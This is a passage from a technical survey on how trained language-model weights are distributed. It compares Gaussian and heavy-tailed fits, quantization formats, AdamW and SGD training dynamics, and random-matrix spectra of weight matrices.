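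The Gaussian assumption also works better when the levels are chosen better. Blumenberg, Graave and Fingscheidt (2025), in *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)*, assumed Gaussian weights but chose levels to minimise the error after multiplying by $M$ again. On Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, these levels gave rounding errors no higher than those of NF4 and AF4. Storing outliers separately in 16 bits further reduced the error and the perplexity in every case. For blocks of 64, the outlier threshold is about 3.35 times the block's standard deviation, so the method in effect treats the weights as Gaussian except for the outliers it stores separately.

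Several newer methods make the weights more Gaussian before rounding them, usually with a reversible rotation that replaces each weight with a weighted sum of many weights. Such sums tend towards a Gaussian. In *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks*, Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti (2026) find that the raw weights are bell-shaped with heavier tails than a Gaussian, and use a rotation to bring them closer to one. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) calls raw weights "far from Gaussian", with large outliers concentrated in a few channels, but reports that a Gaussian closely matches the preprocessed weights of seven models. A good fit after preprocessing is little evidence about the original weights, which are the ones someone interpreting the model wants to read.

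Other formats depend less on one assumed shape. *CubicQuant* (2026) fits a separate set of levels to each group of weights. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes NVFP4, which uses a fixed grid of magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and a shared scale for every 16 weights. *WaterSIC* rounds weights to an evenly spaced grid and then compresses the resulting integers, so a rare large weight gets a longer code. Its theory assumes Gaussian weights, which the paper calls "certainly not a precise model", yet the method set records at 1 to 4 bits per weight.

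### Reconciling ν with the near-Gaussian feed-forward matrices

The single-digit values of $\nu$ seem to conflict with Ding's nearly Gaussian feed-forward matrices. To compare them, one can calculate the Weibull shape $k$ that a Student-t would get under Ding's middle-80% fit. The calculation is the one for the Gaussian reference value with Student-t quantiles put in:

$$k(\nu) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_\nu, Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(g_\nu)}, \qquad g_\nu(F) = \ln t_\nu^{-1}\left(\frac{1+F}{2}\right),$$

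where $t_\nu^{-1}$ is the Student-t quantile function and $Y = \ln(-\ln(1-F))$ as before. For $\nu$ of 5 or more, the result is close to $1.205 - 0.28/\nu$.

| $\nu$ | $k$ | Where this $\nu$ comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.66 | 1.01 | Dotzel and colleagues' average for Mistral-7B |
| 5 | 1.15 | The SF4 format |
| 6.78 | 1.16 | Dotzel and colleagues' average for LLaMA2-7B |
| 10 | 1.18 | Their cutoff for calling a distribution normal |
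| 25 | 1.195 | Ding's feed-forward median |
| Infinite | 1.205 | Gaussian |

Both studies include Mistral-7B, so the choice of models can't explain the gap. An average $\nu$ of 1.66 corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.01, but Ding's medians for Mistral-7B are at least 1.186 for the feed-forward matrices and 1.10 for the query and key matrices.

Pooling doesn't explain it either. Both studies fitted one matrix at a time, and differences in spread between the rows of a matrix would affect both fits.

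The tails account for part of the difference, since Dotzel and colleagues fitted all the weights and Ding left out the largest and smallest. In Qwen models, Babaoglu and colleagues measured excess kurtosis between 0.7 and 6.1 depending on the matrix type, which corresponds to a Student-t with $\nu$ between about 13 and 5. Counts of the weights beyond $3\sigma$, which a few extreme weights can't inflate, suggest lighter tails. A Student-t with $\nu = 6.78$, the average for LLaMA2-7B, would put almost 1% of weights beyond $3\sigma$, about twice the share that Si, Jiang and Shen counted in LLaMA-7B.

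Some of the fits themselves also seem to have gone wrong. Dotzel and colleagues list identical figures for two unrelated models, BLOOM-560M and Falcon-7B, for both weights and activations. For BERT, the fitted Student-t was further from the weights than the fitted Gaussian by 0.069 in Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. A Student-t can approximate a Gaussian arbitrarily closely, so a good fit should never be that much worse. The $\nu$ of 1.66 for Mistral-7B is also doubtful. It implies infinite variance, but in their example matrix from that model, narrowing the Gaussian to 0.6 of its fitted width was enough to match the peak, which suggests a $\nu$ of about 3. Their averages are reasonable evidence that many weight distributions have heavier tails than a Gaussian, but they are poor estimates of how much heavier those tails are.

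### What counts as adequate for a number format

A number format is adequate if the compressed model still works, which depends mostly on the average rounding error across all the weights. By that standard, a Gaussian describes the weights well enough for 4-bit storage in small blocks, where NF4 performs similarly to formats designed for heavier tails.

The normal fit can fail when all the weights in a matrix share one scale. Orr and colleagues compressed Llama 3.1 8B to 3 bits with a single scale per matrix and measured the change in its predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when predictions are identical. The divergence was 9.1, and the model scored near chance on several tasks. Storing the largest 0.1% of weights separately reduced the divergence to 0.50.

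Small blocks hide this problem because the software stores the largest weight in each block at higher precision. If the weights were independent draws from a Student-t with $\nu = 5$, about 96% of those beyond $5\sigma$ would be the largest in their block of 64, so the format would preserve them almost exactly, whatever distribution its designers had assumed. The other weights in those blocks would be rounded more coarsely.

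NF4's accuracy is therefore evidence about the body of the distribution, but it provides very little evidence about the far tail, where someone would look for unusual connections.

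## Why training preserves a bell shape or produces heavy tails

Conjecture offered two explanations for GPT-2's bell-shaped weights. The weights may have started Gaussian and changed little, or each one may be the sum of so many weakly related updates that it becomes Gaussian regardless of where it started. Theorists who study heavy tails have described another process, in which random noise both multiplies a weight and adds to it.

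### Wide networks that stay near their starting weights

Some networks learn without moving their weights far. Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, trained networks with two hidden layers on small images. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts from each weight the gradient of the error on a batch of examples, multiplied by a learning rate. Before training, they set some of the weights between the hidden layers to zero, so that the others formed the letter "a" in the matrix. In a network with 512 units per layer, the letter was still clearly visible after 1,000 epochs. In one with 256 units, it faded and then vanished when the training error jumped. The behaviour changed at about 300 units per layer.

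Most weights in the wide network ended training very close to their initial values. Those values came from a uniform distribution, so the histogram should have stayed roughly flat. Such small changes preserve the initial shape of the distribution, so they explain a bell curve only when the weights started with one.

A wide layer can learn from small weight changes because coordinated changes add up faster than random weights do. In a unit with $n$ inputs of similar size, random weights of size $1/\sqrt{n}$ partly cancel and give a sum of about 1. Changes of size $1/n$ can shift that sum by 1 if they all push it the same way. For 4,096 inputs, these sizes are 0.016 and 0.00024, so each weight needs to move by only 1.6% of its typical size. Wang and Aitchison (2024) recount this argument for the first update in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, but many such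 changes can accumulate over a whole run. According to the review by Jesus and colleagues, theorists have proved that weights stay close to their starting values throughout training in the limit of infinite width, but others doubt that this regime can explain what networks achieve on hard tasks.

### How far Pythia's weights moved

The Pythia models allow a direct test, because their developers released the starting weights. Ding compared the starting matrix $W_0$ with the final matrix $W_T$ for 360 matrices from five models, using two measures:

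$$\text{displacement} = \frac{\|W_T - W_0\|}{\|W_0\|}, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{\langle W_T, W_0\rangle}{\|W_T\|\,\|W_0\|}.$$

The norm $\|W\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and $\langle W_T, W_0\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The displacement was greater than 1 in 347 of the 360 matrices, which means each of those matrices moved further than the norm of its starting matrix. The median displacements for the five models ranged from 1.0 to 7.9.

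A matrix could have a large displacement just by scaling up, but its cosine with the starting matrix would still be 1. The median cosines were between 0.03 and 0.47. The squared cosine is the share of the final matrix's squared norm that lies along the starting matrix, so that share was between 0.1% and 22%. In Pythia-160m, where Ding followed ten checkpoints, the weights' similarity to their starting values declined smoothly over the whole run rather than dropping abruptly early on.

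Yet the Weibull shape $k$ of the feed-forward and attention output matrices hardly changed. In Pythia-160m, its median moved by about 1%. These results rule out the explanation that the weights look Gaussian because they are still close to their original Gaussian values.

How far a matrix moves from its starting values doesn't predict whether it keeps its shape. The matrices on the output side of each layer stayed close to Gaussian, although their median cosines with their starting values were only 0.03 to 0.09. The fused query, key and value matrices changed shape the most, yet they are among the input-side matrices, which generally kept more of their starting values in the larger models. Ding does not explain why the shape survives, and the result is limited to Pythia.

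### A weight as a sum of updates

The second explanation starts from the training rule. At step $t$, AdamW changes a weight $w$ according to

$$w_t = (1-\eta\rho)\,w_{t-1} - \eta\,u_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\rho$ is the weight decay, and $u_t$ is a running average of the gradient divided by the gradient's recent typical size. Applying the rule $T$ times gives

$$w_T = (1-\eta\rho)^T w_0 - \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta\rho)^{T-t}\,u_t.$$

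Because $\eta\rho$ is tiny, $(1-\eta\rho)^T$ is very nearly $e^{-T/\tau}$, with a memory time of

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\rho}$$

steps. An update made $\tau$ steps ago counts for 37% as much as a new one, and the starting value fades at the same rate. Wang and Aitchison therefore describe a trained weight as a moving average of its recent updates. They found that the best memory time, measured in passes through the data, stays roughly constant across model and dataset sizes. As *Straight to Zero* (2025) points out, weaker weight decay lengthens the memory and gives early updates more influence.

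The settings that Ding lists for Pythia, with $\rho = 0.01$ and 143,000 steps, give these values:

| Pythia model | Peak learning rate | Memory time in steps | Share of start left by decay | Growth in scale, attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70m | 0.001 | 100,000 | 24% | 1.4× |
| 160m | 0.0006 | 167,000 | 42% | 2.9× |
| 410m | 0.0003 | 333,000 | 65% | 7.8× |
| 1B | 0.0003 | 333,000 | 65% | 7.7× |
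| 6.9B | 0.00012 | 833,000 | 84% | 5.9× |

The shares are lower limits because the learning rate was below its peak for most of the run. Decay alone clearly did not erase the starting weights. In the larger models, the updates mostly outweighed them and may also have cancelled part of them. If the 6.9B model's updates had been unrelated to its starting weights, the cosine for its attention output matrices would be at least about 0.84/5.9, or 0.14. However, the measured medians on the output side were no higher than 0.09 at any size.

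Weight decay matters more in other models. Ding lists a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1 for LLaMA-3-8B, which give a memory time of 33,000 steps. Over 500,000 steps with those settings, decay would shrink the initial weights' contribution to about 0.06% of its original size, even if the learning rate averaged only half its peak.

If the updates to a weight are independent and have mean zero, variance $s^2$ and excess kurtosis $\kappa$, then after several memory times

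$$\mathrm{Var}(w) \approx \frac{\eta s^2}{2\rho}, \qquad \text{excess kurtosis of } w \approx \frac{\kappa}{\tau}.$$

Long sums tend towards a Gaussian because of the central limit theorem. With a memory time of 100,000 steps, even updates with an excess kurtosis of 1,000 would produce a weight with an excess kurtosis of 0.01. The trained weights can therefore be close to Gaussian even when the individual updates are far from it.

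The evidence for the variance formula is mixed. Ding found that the typical weight size in five Pythia models followed $\sqrt{\eta/\rho}$ with a correlation of 0.94, though individual models were off by 7% to 36%. All five models have the same weight decay, so this tests only the effect of the learning rate, and most of them stopped training before one full memory time. OLMo-1 and OLMo-2 have the same published learning rate and weight decay, but their weights differ fivefold in scale.

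Conjecture proposed testing whether weights that start out non-Gaussian become Gaussian during training. Hirst and Ramgoolam's networks with uniform starting weights allow this test. The weights could look Gaussian even if the starting values still contributed to them. If uniform starting weights supplied 22% of the final variance, the largest share implied by Pythia's median cosines, and the rest were Gaussian, the excess kurtosis would be $-1.2 \times 0.22^2$, or about −0.06, which few histograms could show.

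### When the central limit argument fails

The argument describes the random part of the updates, but training also pushes many weights steadily in one direction. Suppose each update has a constant part $\mu$ and a random part of typical size $s$. If decay is negligible, the constant parts add up to $T\mu$ after $T$ steps, while the random parts add up to about $\sqrt{T}s$. Over 143,000 steps, the two totals are equal when $\mu$ is about 0.26% of $s$. Even a weak steady push can therefore largely determine where a weight ends up, and the theorem describes only the random scatter around that point.

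The histogram of a trained matrix then shows the values that training moves the weights toward, blurred by noise. It could still be Gaussian if each of these values combined many small contributions from the data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

A histogram also mixes different weights, so it is Gaussian only if their spreads are similar. Adam helps keep them similar by dividing each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, which gives all weights steps of roughly the same length. But if a gradient becomes much smaller than the constant Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, Adam barely moves the weight, and decay would shrink it towards zero. This could produce something like the suppressed channels Ding found in Qwen2.5-7B, where 5,031 channels (26.6% of the total) have small weights in all three feed-forward matrices of one block. At that model's listed settings, a weight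 would need about 230,000 steps without gradient updates to shrink a thousandfold. Ding's measurements do not show whether this happened.

Sums of independent updates also fail to become Gaussian if the updates have infinite variance. This can happen under plain SGD, where the step is proportional to the gradient, but not easily under Adam, where each step is about as large as the learning rate however large the gradient is.

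### Noise that multiplies the weight

Heavy tails can arise from perfectly well-behaved data if the size of the noise depends on the weight. The simplest case is a single weight $w$ that SGD trains to predict $y$ from $x$ as $wx$. The squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$ has the gradient $x^2w - xy$, so one step is

$$w \to (1-\eta h)\,w + \eta xy, \qquad h = x^2.$$

Here $h$ is the curvature of the error, which differs between examples, so each step multiplies the weight by a random factor and then adds noise. If $h$ were constant, the rule would have the same form as AdamW's decay, and Gaussian noise would give a Gaussian weight. But whenever $\eta h$ exceeds 2, the factor is below −1, so the step overshoots the target and lands further away on the other side, and a run of these overshoots produces an extreme weight.

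How heavy the tail becomes follows from a short calculation. Suppose that after long training the probability of a weight larger than $z$ is $P(|w|>z) \approx Cz^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the tail index. Far out in the tail the added noise is negligible, so $|w|$ exceeds $z$ after a step if it exceeded $z/|1-\eta h|$ before. Training has settled down, so the probability must be the same before and after:

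$$Cz^{-\alpha} = E\left[C\left(\frac{z}{|1-\eta h|}\right)^{-\alpha}\right] = Cz^{-\alpha}\,E|1-\eta h|^{\alpha}.$$

The tail index is therefore the positive solution of

$$E|1-\eta h|^{\alpha} = 1.$$

Such a solution describes a stable outcome only if the factor shrinks the weight on average (in the sense that $E\ln|1-\eta h|$ is negative) but sometimes exceeds 1 in absolute value. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. This $\alpha$ can be above 2, unlike the index of a stable distribution. A Student-t with $\nu = \alpha$ has tails that decay at the same rate.

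Take a case where $\eta h$ is either 0.5 or 2.5, so that a step multiplies the weight by 0.5 or −1.5. With equal odds, the equation is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.5^{\alpha} + 1.5^{\alpha}\right) = 1,$$

which $\alpha = 1$ solves. The tail is as heavy as a Cauchy distribution's, and even the average size of the weight is infinite. If the odds are 80 to 20 in favour of 0.5, the solution is about 3.8. The variance is then finite, but the kurtosis is still infinite. Doubling $z$ halves the chance of exceeding it in the first case and cuts it about fourteenfold in the second. If $\eta h$ always lies between 0 and 2, the factor never exceeds 1 and there is no power-law tail from this source.

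### What the theory proves

Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, proved the corresponding result for linear regression with many weights. For Gaussian inputs, the tails get heavier with a larger learning rate, greater curvature or more weights, and lighter with a larger batch. When training converges at all, the variance is infinite if

$$\eta > \frac{2b}{\sigma^2(d+b+1)},$$

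where $b$ is the batch size, $d$ the number of weights and $\sigma^2$ the variance of each input. With 100 weights and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the threshold is 0.020 for single examples and 0.33 for batches of 20. Averaging over a batch makes an extreme curvature less likely, which is why the larger batch tolerates a larger learning rate.

Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, cover a much wider class of training rules. If a rule shrinks the weights on average but has some chance of expanding them however large they already are, the tail of the weight distribution lies between two power laws. They also argue that more varied data and stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights, similar to weight decay) make tails heavier.

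Regularisation makes the tail heavier when the expansion comes from overshooting. In the example with odds of 80 to 20, a decay of 0.1 per step changes the factors to 0.4 and −1.6 and lowers $\alpha$ from 3.8 to 3.3. But a network's error surface also has regions of negative curvature, where the factor is above 1 without any overshoot. In those regions, decay reduces the factor and makes the tail lighter. Either effect would be tiny in Ding's language models, where the decay per step is at most 0.00005.

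Both theories assume a constant learning rate and an endless supply of fresh examples. Lehman Pavasovic, Durmus and Simsekli (2023), in *Approximate Heavy Tails in Offline (Multi-Pass) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied training that reuses a finite dataset. A finite dataset has a largest curvature, so a small enough learning rate rules out overshooting, whereas unlimited Gaussian data will eventually contain an example with $\eta h$ above 2. For linear regression and a class of similarly well-behaved problems, they proved that the tail approximately follows the power law, with an error that shrinks as the dataset grows.

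Their error term falls off as $1/z$, which is slower than the power law itself when $\alpha$ is above 1, so the result constrains moderately large weights but not the most extreme ones. They also know of no popular non-convex problem that meets all of Hodgkinson and Mahoney's conditions. Neural network training is non-convex, so for real networks the theory is an analogy that needs experimental support.

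The theorems describe how the weights are distributed across many runs, or over one very long run. Even where they hold, they don't predict a heavy-tailed histogram for a single matrix. In the regression case with Gaussian inputs, no direction is special, so the vector of deviations from the best weights is equally likely to point in any direction. The entries of a long vector with a random direction look Gaussian, so each run would give a bell curve, occasionally a very wide one. A single matrix would have a heavy-tailed histogram only if its weights fluctuated more or less separately.

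### Experiments on learning rate and batch size

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues first simulated linear regression with 100 weights, using 1,600 runs for each setting. As their theory predicts, the estimated $\alpha$ fell as the learning rate $\eta$ rose or the batch size $b$ shrank, and it followed the ratio $\eta/b$ closely. At large ratios, $\alpha$ dropped below 1.

They then trained small fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps, with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 and batches of one to ten images. Repeating each run 1,600 times would have taken too much computation, so they treated each layer's weights as independent draws from one stable distribution. In every layer, $\alpha$ fell as $\eta/b$ rose. In an 11-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10, the same pattern held in layers 2 to 8, while layers 1, 9 and 10 looked Gaussian at every setting.

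These experiments are decent evidence that the learning rate and batch size affect the weights' distribution, but weaker evidence that multiplicative noise is the cause. After 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, many weights may have barely left their starting values, which would give an estimated $\alpha$ near 2 regardless of the noise. Part of the trend could therefore reflect how far training had progressed. Positive correlation between weights can also lower the estimated $\alpha$, even if no weight is extreme, because the estimator compares the size of sums of weights with that of single weights, and sums of positively correlated weights grow faster than sums of independent ones.

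Karmakar and Mukherjee (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Occurrence of Heavy-Tails in Training a ReLU*, found the opposite trends for a single ReLU unit. With 100 inputs and batches of 4 to 700 examples, tails became heavier as batches grew beyond a certain size. More inputs gave lighter tails. In their main experiments, though, another ReLU unit had generated the labels, so a perfect solution existed and the noise vanished as the weights approached it. The errors were below a millionth when they measured the tail, so $\alpha$ probably describes the last stages of convergence more than a lasting fluctuation. Their smaller classification experiments had no perfect solution but showed the same trends. At the least, the linear theory's predictions don't automatically carry over to nonlinear units.

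### Adam and language model training

Adam largely removes the multiplying effect. In the regression example, the gradient of a weight far from its target is roughly proportional to the distance, and so is the SGD step. Adam divides the gradient by its recent size, so the step stays close to $\eta$ instead of growing with the distance. When Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues repeated their regression experiment with RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales gradients in a similar way, most estimates of $\alpha$ were around 2, the Gaussian value. Hodgkinson and Mahoney also say that momentum and Adam can prevent heavy-tailed fluctuations.

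AdamW even puts a hard limit on the size of a weight. If $|u_t|$ never exceeds some value $U$, the update rule implies that a weight's magnitude can never exceed $|w_0| + U/\rho$, so the tail of the weight distribution can't follow a power law indefinitely. With $U$ near 1 and a weight decay of 0.1, the limit is about 10, which is hundreds of standard deviations for a typical language model. This rules out infinite variance, but the tails can still be heavy over the range anyone would measure.

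Pang (2026), in *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, proves that plain Adam converges to points where the error is nearly flat even if the gradient noise has infinite variance. The heavy tails here are an assumption about the gradient noise, so the theorem gives no tail index for the trained weights.

Language model training matches some of the other assumptions better than image classification does. Pythia's developers trained it on a single pass through its data, which is close to the endless supply of fresh examples assumed in the original theorems. But its learning rate was not constant, and *Straight to Zero* argues for lowering the rate to zero. Hodgkinson and Mahoney found that multiplicative noise behaves increasingly like ordinary added noise as the learning rate falls. Batches are also far larger than in the heavy-tail experiments. Even for a model of 124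 million parameters, Wang and Aitchison used 122,880 tokens per update. The falling learning rate and large batches favour lighter tails, which fits the nearly Gaussian feed-forward matrices but does not explain the query and key matrices.

It also doesn't explain the isolated extreme weights, one of which grew in a way that hints at its origin. In Pythia-70m, Ding found no unusual weights after the first step, but by step 5,000 one had reached a size of about 1.0, and the largest was 1.2 at the end of training. The peak learning rate was 0.001. If each step had moved the weights up or down at random by that amount, a weight would typically have moved 0.07 in 5,000 steps, and the largest of the 14 million weights in Ding's sample would have reached about 0.4. Reaching 1.0 takes roughly a thousand full-sized steps in the same direction with none back. Steady pressure explains that better than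 accumulated noise, although the pressure could have come from the data or from a feedback loop in which the weight's growth reinforced itself.

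## Correlations between weights that a histogram cannot show

A weight matrix can contain a strong learned pattern even though its histogram is almost exactly Gaussian. Take a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix $G$ of independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/1,000, so that $\sigma$ is about 0.032, and add one pattern spread over the whole matrix:

$$W = G + 5\,uv^{\mathsf T}.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors whose entries are $\pm 1/\sqrt{1000}$ with random signs. The pattern shifts every weight up or down by 0.005, or about $0.16\sigma$. This raises the variance of the weights by only 2.5% and makes their excess kurtosis about −0.001, a quarter of the standard error for a million weights. The tests of shape described so far would therefore miss the pattern.

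The pattern still has a large effect on what the layer computes. $G$ maps a unit vector to an output of length about one. If the input points along $v$, the output of $W$ is about five times as long. The largest singular value rises from about 2 for $G$ to 5.2 for $W$, so the pattern is obvious in the matrix's spectrum.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Any matrix can be written as $W = USV^{\mathsf T}$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular directions of length one and $S$ holds the singular values $\nu$. The matrix takes each direction in $V$, stretches it by its singular value and sends it to the matching direction in $U$. If the weights are independent, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the distribution of the singular values. For a large matrix with $n$ rows, $m$ columns ($m \le n$) and weights of standard deviation $\sigma$, the density is

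$$P(\nu) = \frac{n/m}{\pi\tilde\sigma^2\nu}\sqrt{(\nu_+^2-\nu^2)(\nu^2-\nu_-^2)}, \qquad \nu_\pm = \tilde\sigma\left(1 \pm \sqrt{m/n}\right), \qquad \tilde\sigma = \sigma\sqrt{n}.$$

Apart from small fluctuations, all singular values lie between the edges $\nu_-$ and $\nu_+$. For a square matrix, their density is a quarter circle from 0 to $2\tilde\sigma$. In the example, $\tilde\sigma$ is 1, so the random part ends at 2. For a matrix four times as tall as it is wide, the singular values run from $0.5\tilde\sigma$ to $1.5\tilde\sigma$.

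The largest singular value of a random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix typically falls within about 1% of the upper edge, 2, so chance cannot explain a value of 5.2.

The law applies to independent weights with mean zero and the same finite variance, whether or not they are Gaussian. Starting weights drawn from a uniform distribution give the same spectrum as Gaussian ones, so agreement with the law is not evidence that individual weights are Gaussian.

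Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, give a formula for how far a single added pattern pulls a singular value out of the random bulk. For a square matrix with $\tilde\sigma = 1$ and a pattern of strength $\theta$, it reduces to

$$\nu_{\max} = \theta + \frac{1}{\theta} \quad \text{if } \theta > 1.$$

With $\theta = 5$, the largest singular value is 5.2. A pattern with $\theta$ below 1 leaves it at 2, so weak patterns may not show up in the spectrum either. Martin and Mahoney note that a good fit to the law doesn't mean a matrix is random, since the learned part may be too weak to detect.

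The formula also applies to a single extreme weight, which is a pattern concentrated in one row and one column. Such a weight creates an outlying singular value only if it is larger than $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is $64\sigma$ in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. A weight at $20\sigma$ would be easy to miss in the spectrum but obvious in a list of the largest weights.

### The shuffling test

An outlying singular value can come from a pattern spread over many weights or from one huge weight. Randomly shuffling the matrix's entries distinguishes the two, because it keeps the histogram the same but destroys any pattern in how the weights are arranged. Shuffling the example matrix lowers its largest singular value to about 2.02, the edge for independent weights with the slightly larger variance. If the matrix instead had a single weight of 5 added to it, the largest singular value would be 5.2 both before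 and after shuffling, since shuffling would only move that weight to another position.

Two simple departures from the zero model can mislead this test:

- **A shift in the mean.** If every entry of $u$ and $v$ has the same sign, the pattern adds 0.005 to every weight. Shuffling cannot remove that, so the mean has to be subtracted first.
- **Rows with unequal spread.** Shuffling the whole matrix evens out the rows, which changes the spectrum even if the weights were independent. Shuffling each row separately would preserve the differences in spread between rows.

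Martin and Mahoney use shuffling when they fit the random part of a spectrum, called the bulk. When a matrix has a few outlying singular values, the variance that fits the bulk is smaller than the variance of the shuffled matrix, because the outliers account for some of the total variance.

### Heavy-tailed spectra in image and language models

Before Conjecture examined GPT-2's singular values, Martin and Mahoney had reported strong departures from the Marchenko–Pastur law in many other networks. They analyzed $\lambda = \nu^2/n$, the squared singular values divided by the number of rows, and compared an old, small network with larger ones.

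The small network was a retrained LeNet5, a digit classifier designed in the 1990s. The Marchenko–Pastur law fitted most of the spectrum of its 2,450 × 500 matrix very well. The bulk ended near $\lambda = 3.5$, and a few separate eigenvalues lay between about 5 and 25. The worked example had the same structure, with a handful of strong patterns added to random weights.

AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, had a very different spectrum. In its first fully connected layer, the bulk had no visible edge and faded into a long tail. In the second layer, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, no choice of variance gave a good fit. A power law $\lambda^{-a}$ fitted the tails, with $a$ = 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02 in the three fully connected layers. Martin and Mahoney report similar tails in 84 layers from image and language-processing models.

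They ordered these spectra from random-like, through a bulk with separate outliers, to fully heavy-tailed, and proposed that better-trained networks are closer to the heavy-tailed end. In a miniature AlexNet, reducing the batch size from 500 to 2 moved the fully connected layers through the whole sequence, while accuracy on new images rose. The experiment shows that training settings influence the spectrum. It is weaker evidence that the heavy tail itself improves accuracy, because batch size affects much else in training.

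A heavy-tailed spectrum is easily confused with heavy-tailed weights, partly because the theory that Martin and Mahoney borrow concerns matrices of independent heavy-tailed entries. Suppose the density of the entries falls off as $|w|^{-(1+\mu)}$, so that $\mu$ plays the role of $\nu$ in a Student-t distribution. If $\mu$ is above 4, the spectrum of a large matrix still follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. If $\mu$ is below 4, the squared singular values also have a power-law tail, with exponent

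$$a = 1 + \frac{\mu}{2}$$

in the limit of large matrices. The researchers matched AlexNet's layers to $\mu$ of about 2.5 or less. Taken literally as a statement about the weights, $\mu = 2.5$ would put the largest of 16.8 million independent Student-t entries at around $400\sigma$.

But they don't take it literally. They use the heavy-tailed random matrix as a model of a strongly correlated one, and state that the weights themselves need not have heavy tails. A calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Give a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix squared singular values that follow a power law with $a = 2.25$, and choose the directions in $U$ and $V$ at random. Each weight is then

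$$w_{ij} = \sum_k \nu_k\,u_{ik}\,v_{jk},$$

a sum of 4,096 small terms, and its excess kurtosis is about

$$\frac{6\sum_k \nu_k^4}{\left(\sum_k \nu_k^2\right)^2},$$

which typically comes to less than 0.1. The histogram would be a near-perfect bell curve, even though the spectrum looks nothing like that of independent weights.

Conversely, independent Student-t weights with $\nu = 5$ have clearly heavy tails, but the spectrum of a large matrix of such weights follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. The histogram and the spectrum therefore have to be measured separately.

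### Do most singular values remain random?

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) took a different view of some of the same networks, arguing in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* that trained weight matrices are mostly random, with the learned information in a few large singular values and their directions. Their main example was a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. After training, most singular values of the second hidden layer's weight matrix still followed a Marchenko–Pastur curve similar to the one before training, with some larger values beyond the curve's upper edge.

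They then looked at the gaps between neighbouring singular values. The singular values of a random matrix repel one another, so very small gaps are rare. After rescaling the values so that the average gap is one everywhere, the gaps $s$ should follow

$$P(s) = \frac{\pi s}{2}\exp\left(-\frac{\pi s^2}{4}\right).$$

Trained matrices from a fully connected network, a small convolutional network, AlexNet and VGG19 all agreed with this curve, with p-values between 0.31 and 0.96. The number of singular values in a window of a given length also fluctuated about as little as random matrix theory predicts.

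These results are compatible with the heavy-tailed spectra because rescaling the gaps removes the overall shape of the spectrum. A matrix with a long tail of singular values can therefore have the same gap distribution as one that follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. The test is fairly weak for small matrices. With 512 singular values, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level detects only differences larger than about 0.06 between the cumulative distributions.

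A third test checked whether the entries of each direction in $V$ look like draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$, as they should in a random matrix with $m$ columns. Thamm and colleagues found that most directions passed, but those with the largest singular values tended to fail. Failure is good evidence of structure, but we can infer little from a pass. The pattern added in the worked example would pass if $u$ and $v$ had Gaussian entries, even though it is the only structure in the matrix.

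The two groups disagree about the tail. Thamm and colleagues used the Hill estimator, which averages the local slope of the tail on logarithmic axes. For a power law, the estimate stays constant over a long stretch of the tail. They found no such stretch in any of their networks, including AlexNet and VGG19. This is a stricter check than fitting a power law to a density, because the fit returns an exponent whether or not the tail is straight on those axes. AlexNet's spectrum has a long tail, but the evidence that it follows a power law is weak.

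Most of a matrix's singular values can be random without most of its weights being random. Each weight is a sum over all the singular directions, so the learned and random parts are mixed throughout the matrix. In the worked example, 999 of the 1,000 singular values look random, but the learned pattern contributes to every one of the million weights.

### Small singular values in transformers

The case for examining only the largest singular values is weaker in language models. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) analysed BERT, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three, the query matrices had many singular values above the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, while those of the attention output matrices stayed close to the distribution. Pythia's two feed-forward matrices had singular values both above the upper edge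 and below the lower edge.

A random square matrix already has some singular values close to zero, so it would be hard to notice if training had reduced one. Pythia's feed-forward matrices are four times as long on one side as on the other, and the smallest singular value of a random matrix of that shape is a third of the largest. Training can push a singular value well below that level, which suppresses one part of the input relative to the rest.

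Staats and colleagues tested whether the outliers reflected the data by comparing each matrix's input directions with the directions in which the layer's inputs vary most and least. They scored each match by its largest dot product, which is 1 for identical directions. In one of BERT's feed-forward matrices, directions whose singular values fell outside the random range scored above 0.5, and the rest scored much lower. Random directions in a space of 768 dimensions would score about 0.12. In Pythia, the matches for large singular values appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, but those for the smallest ones emerged only late.

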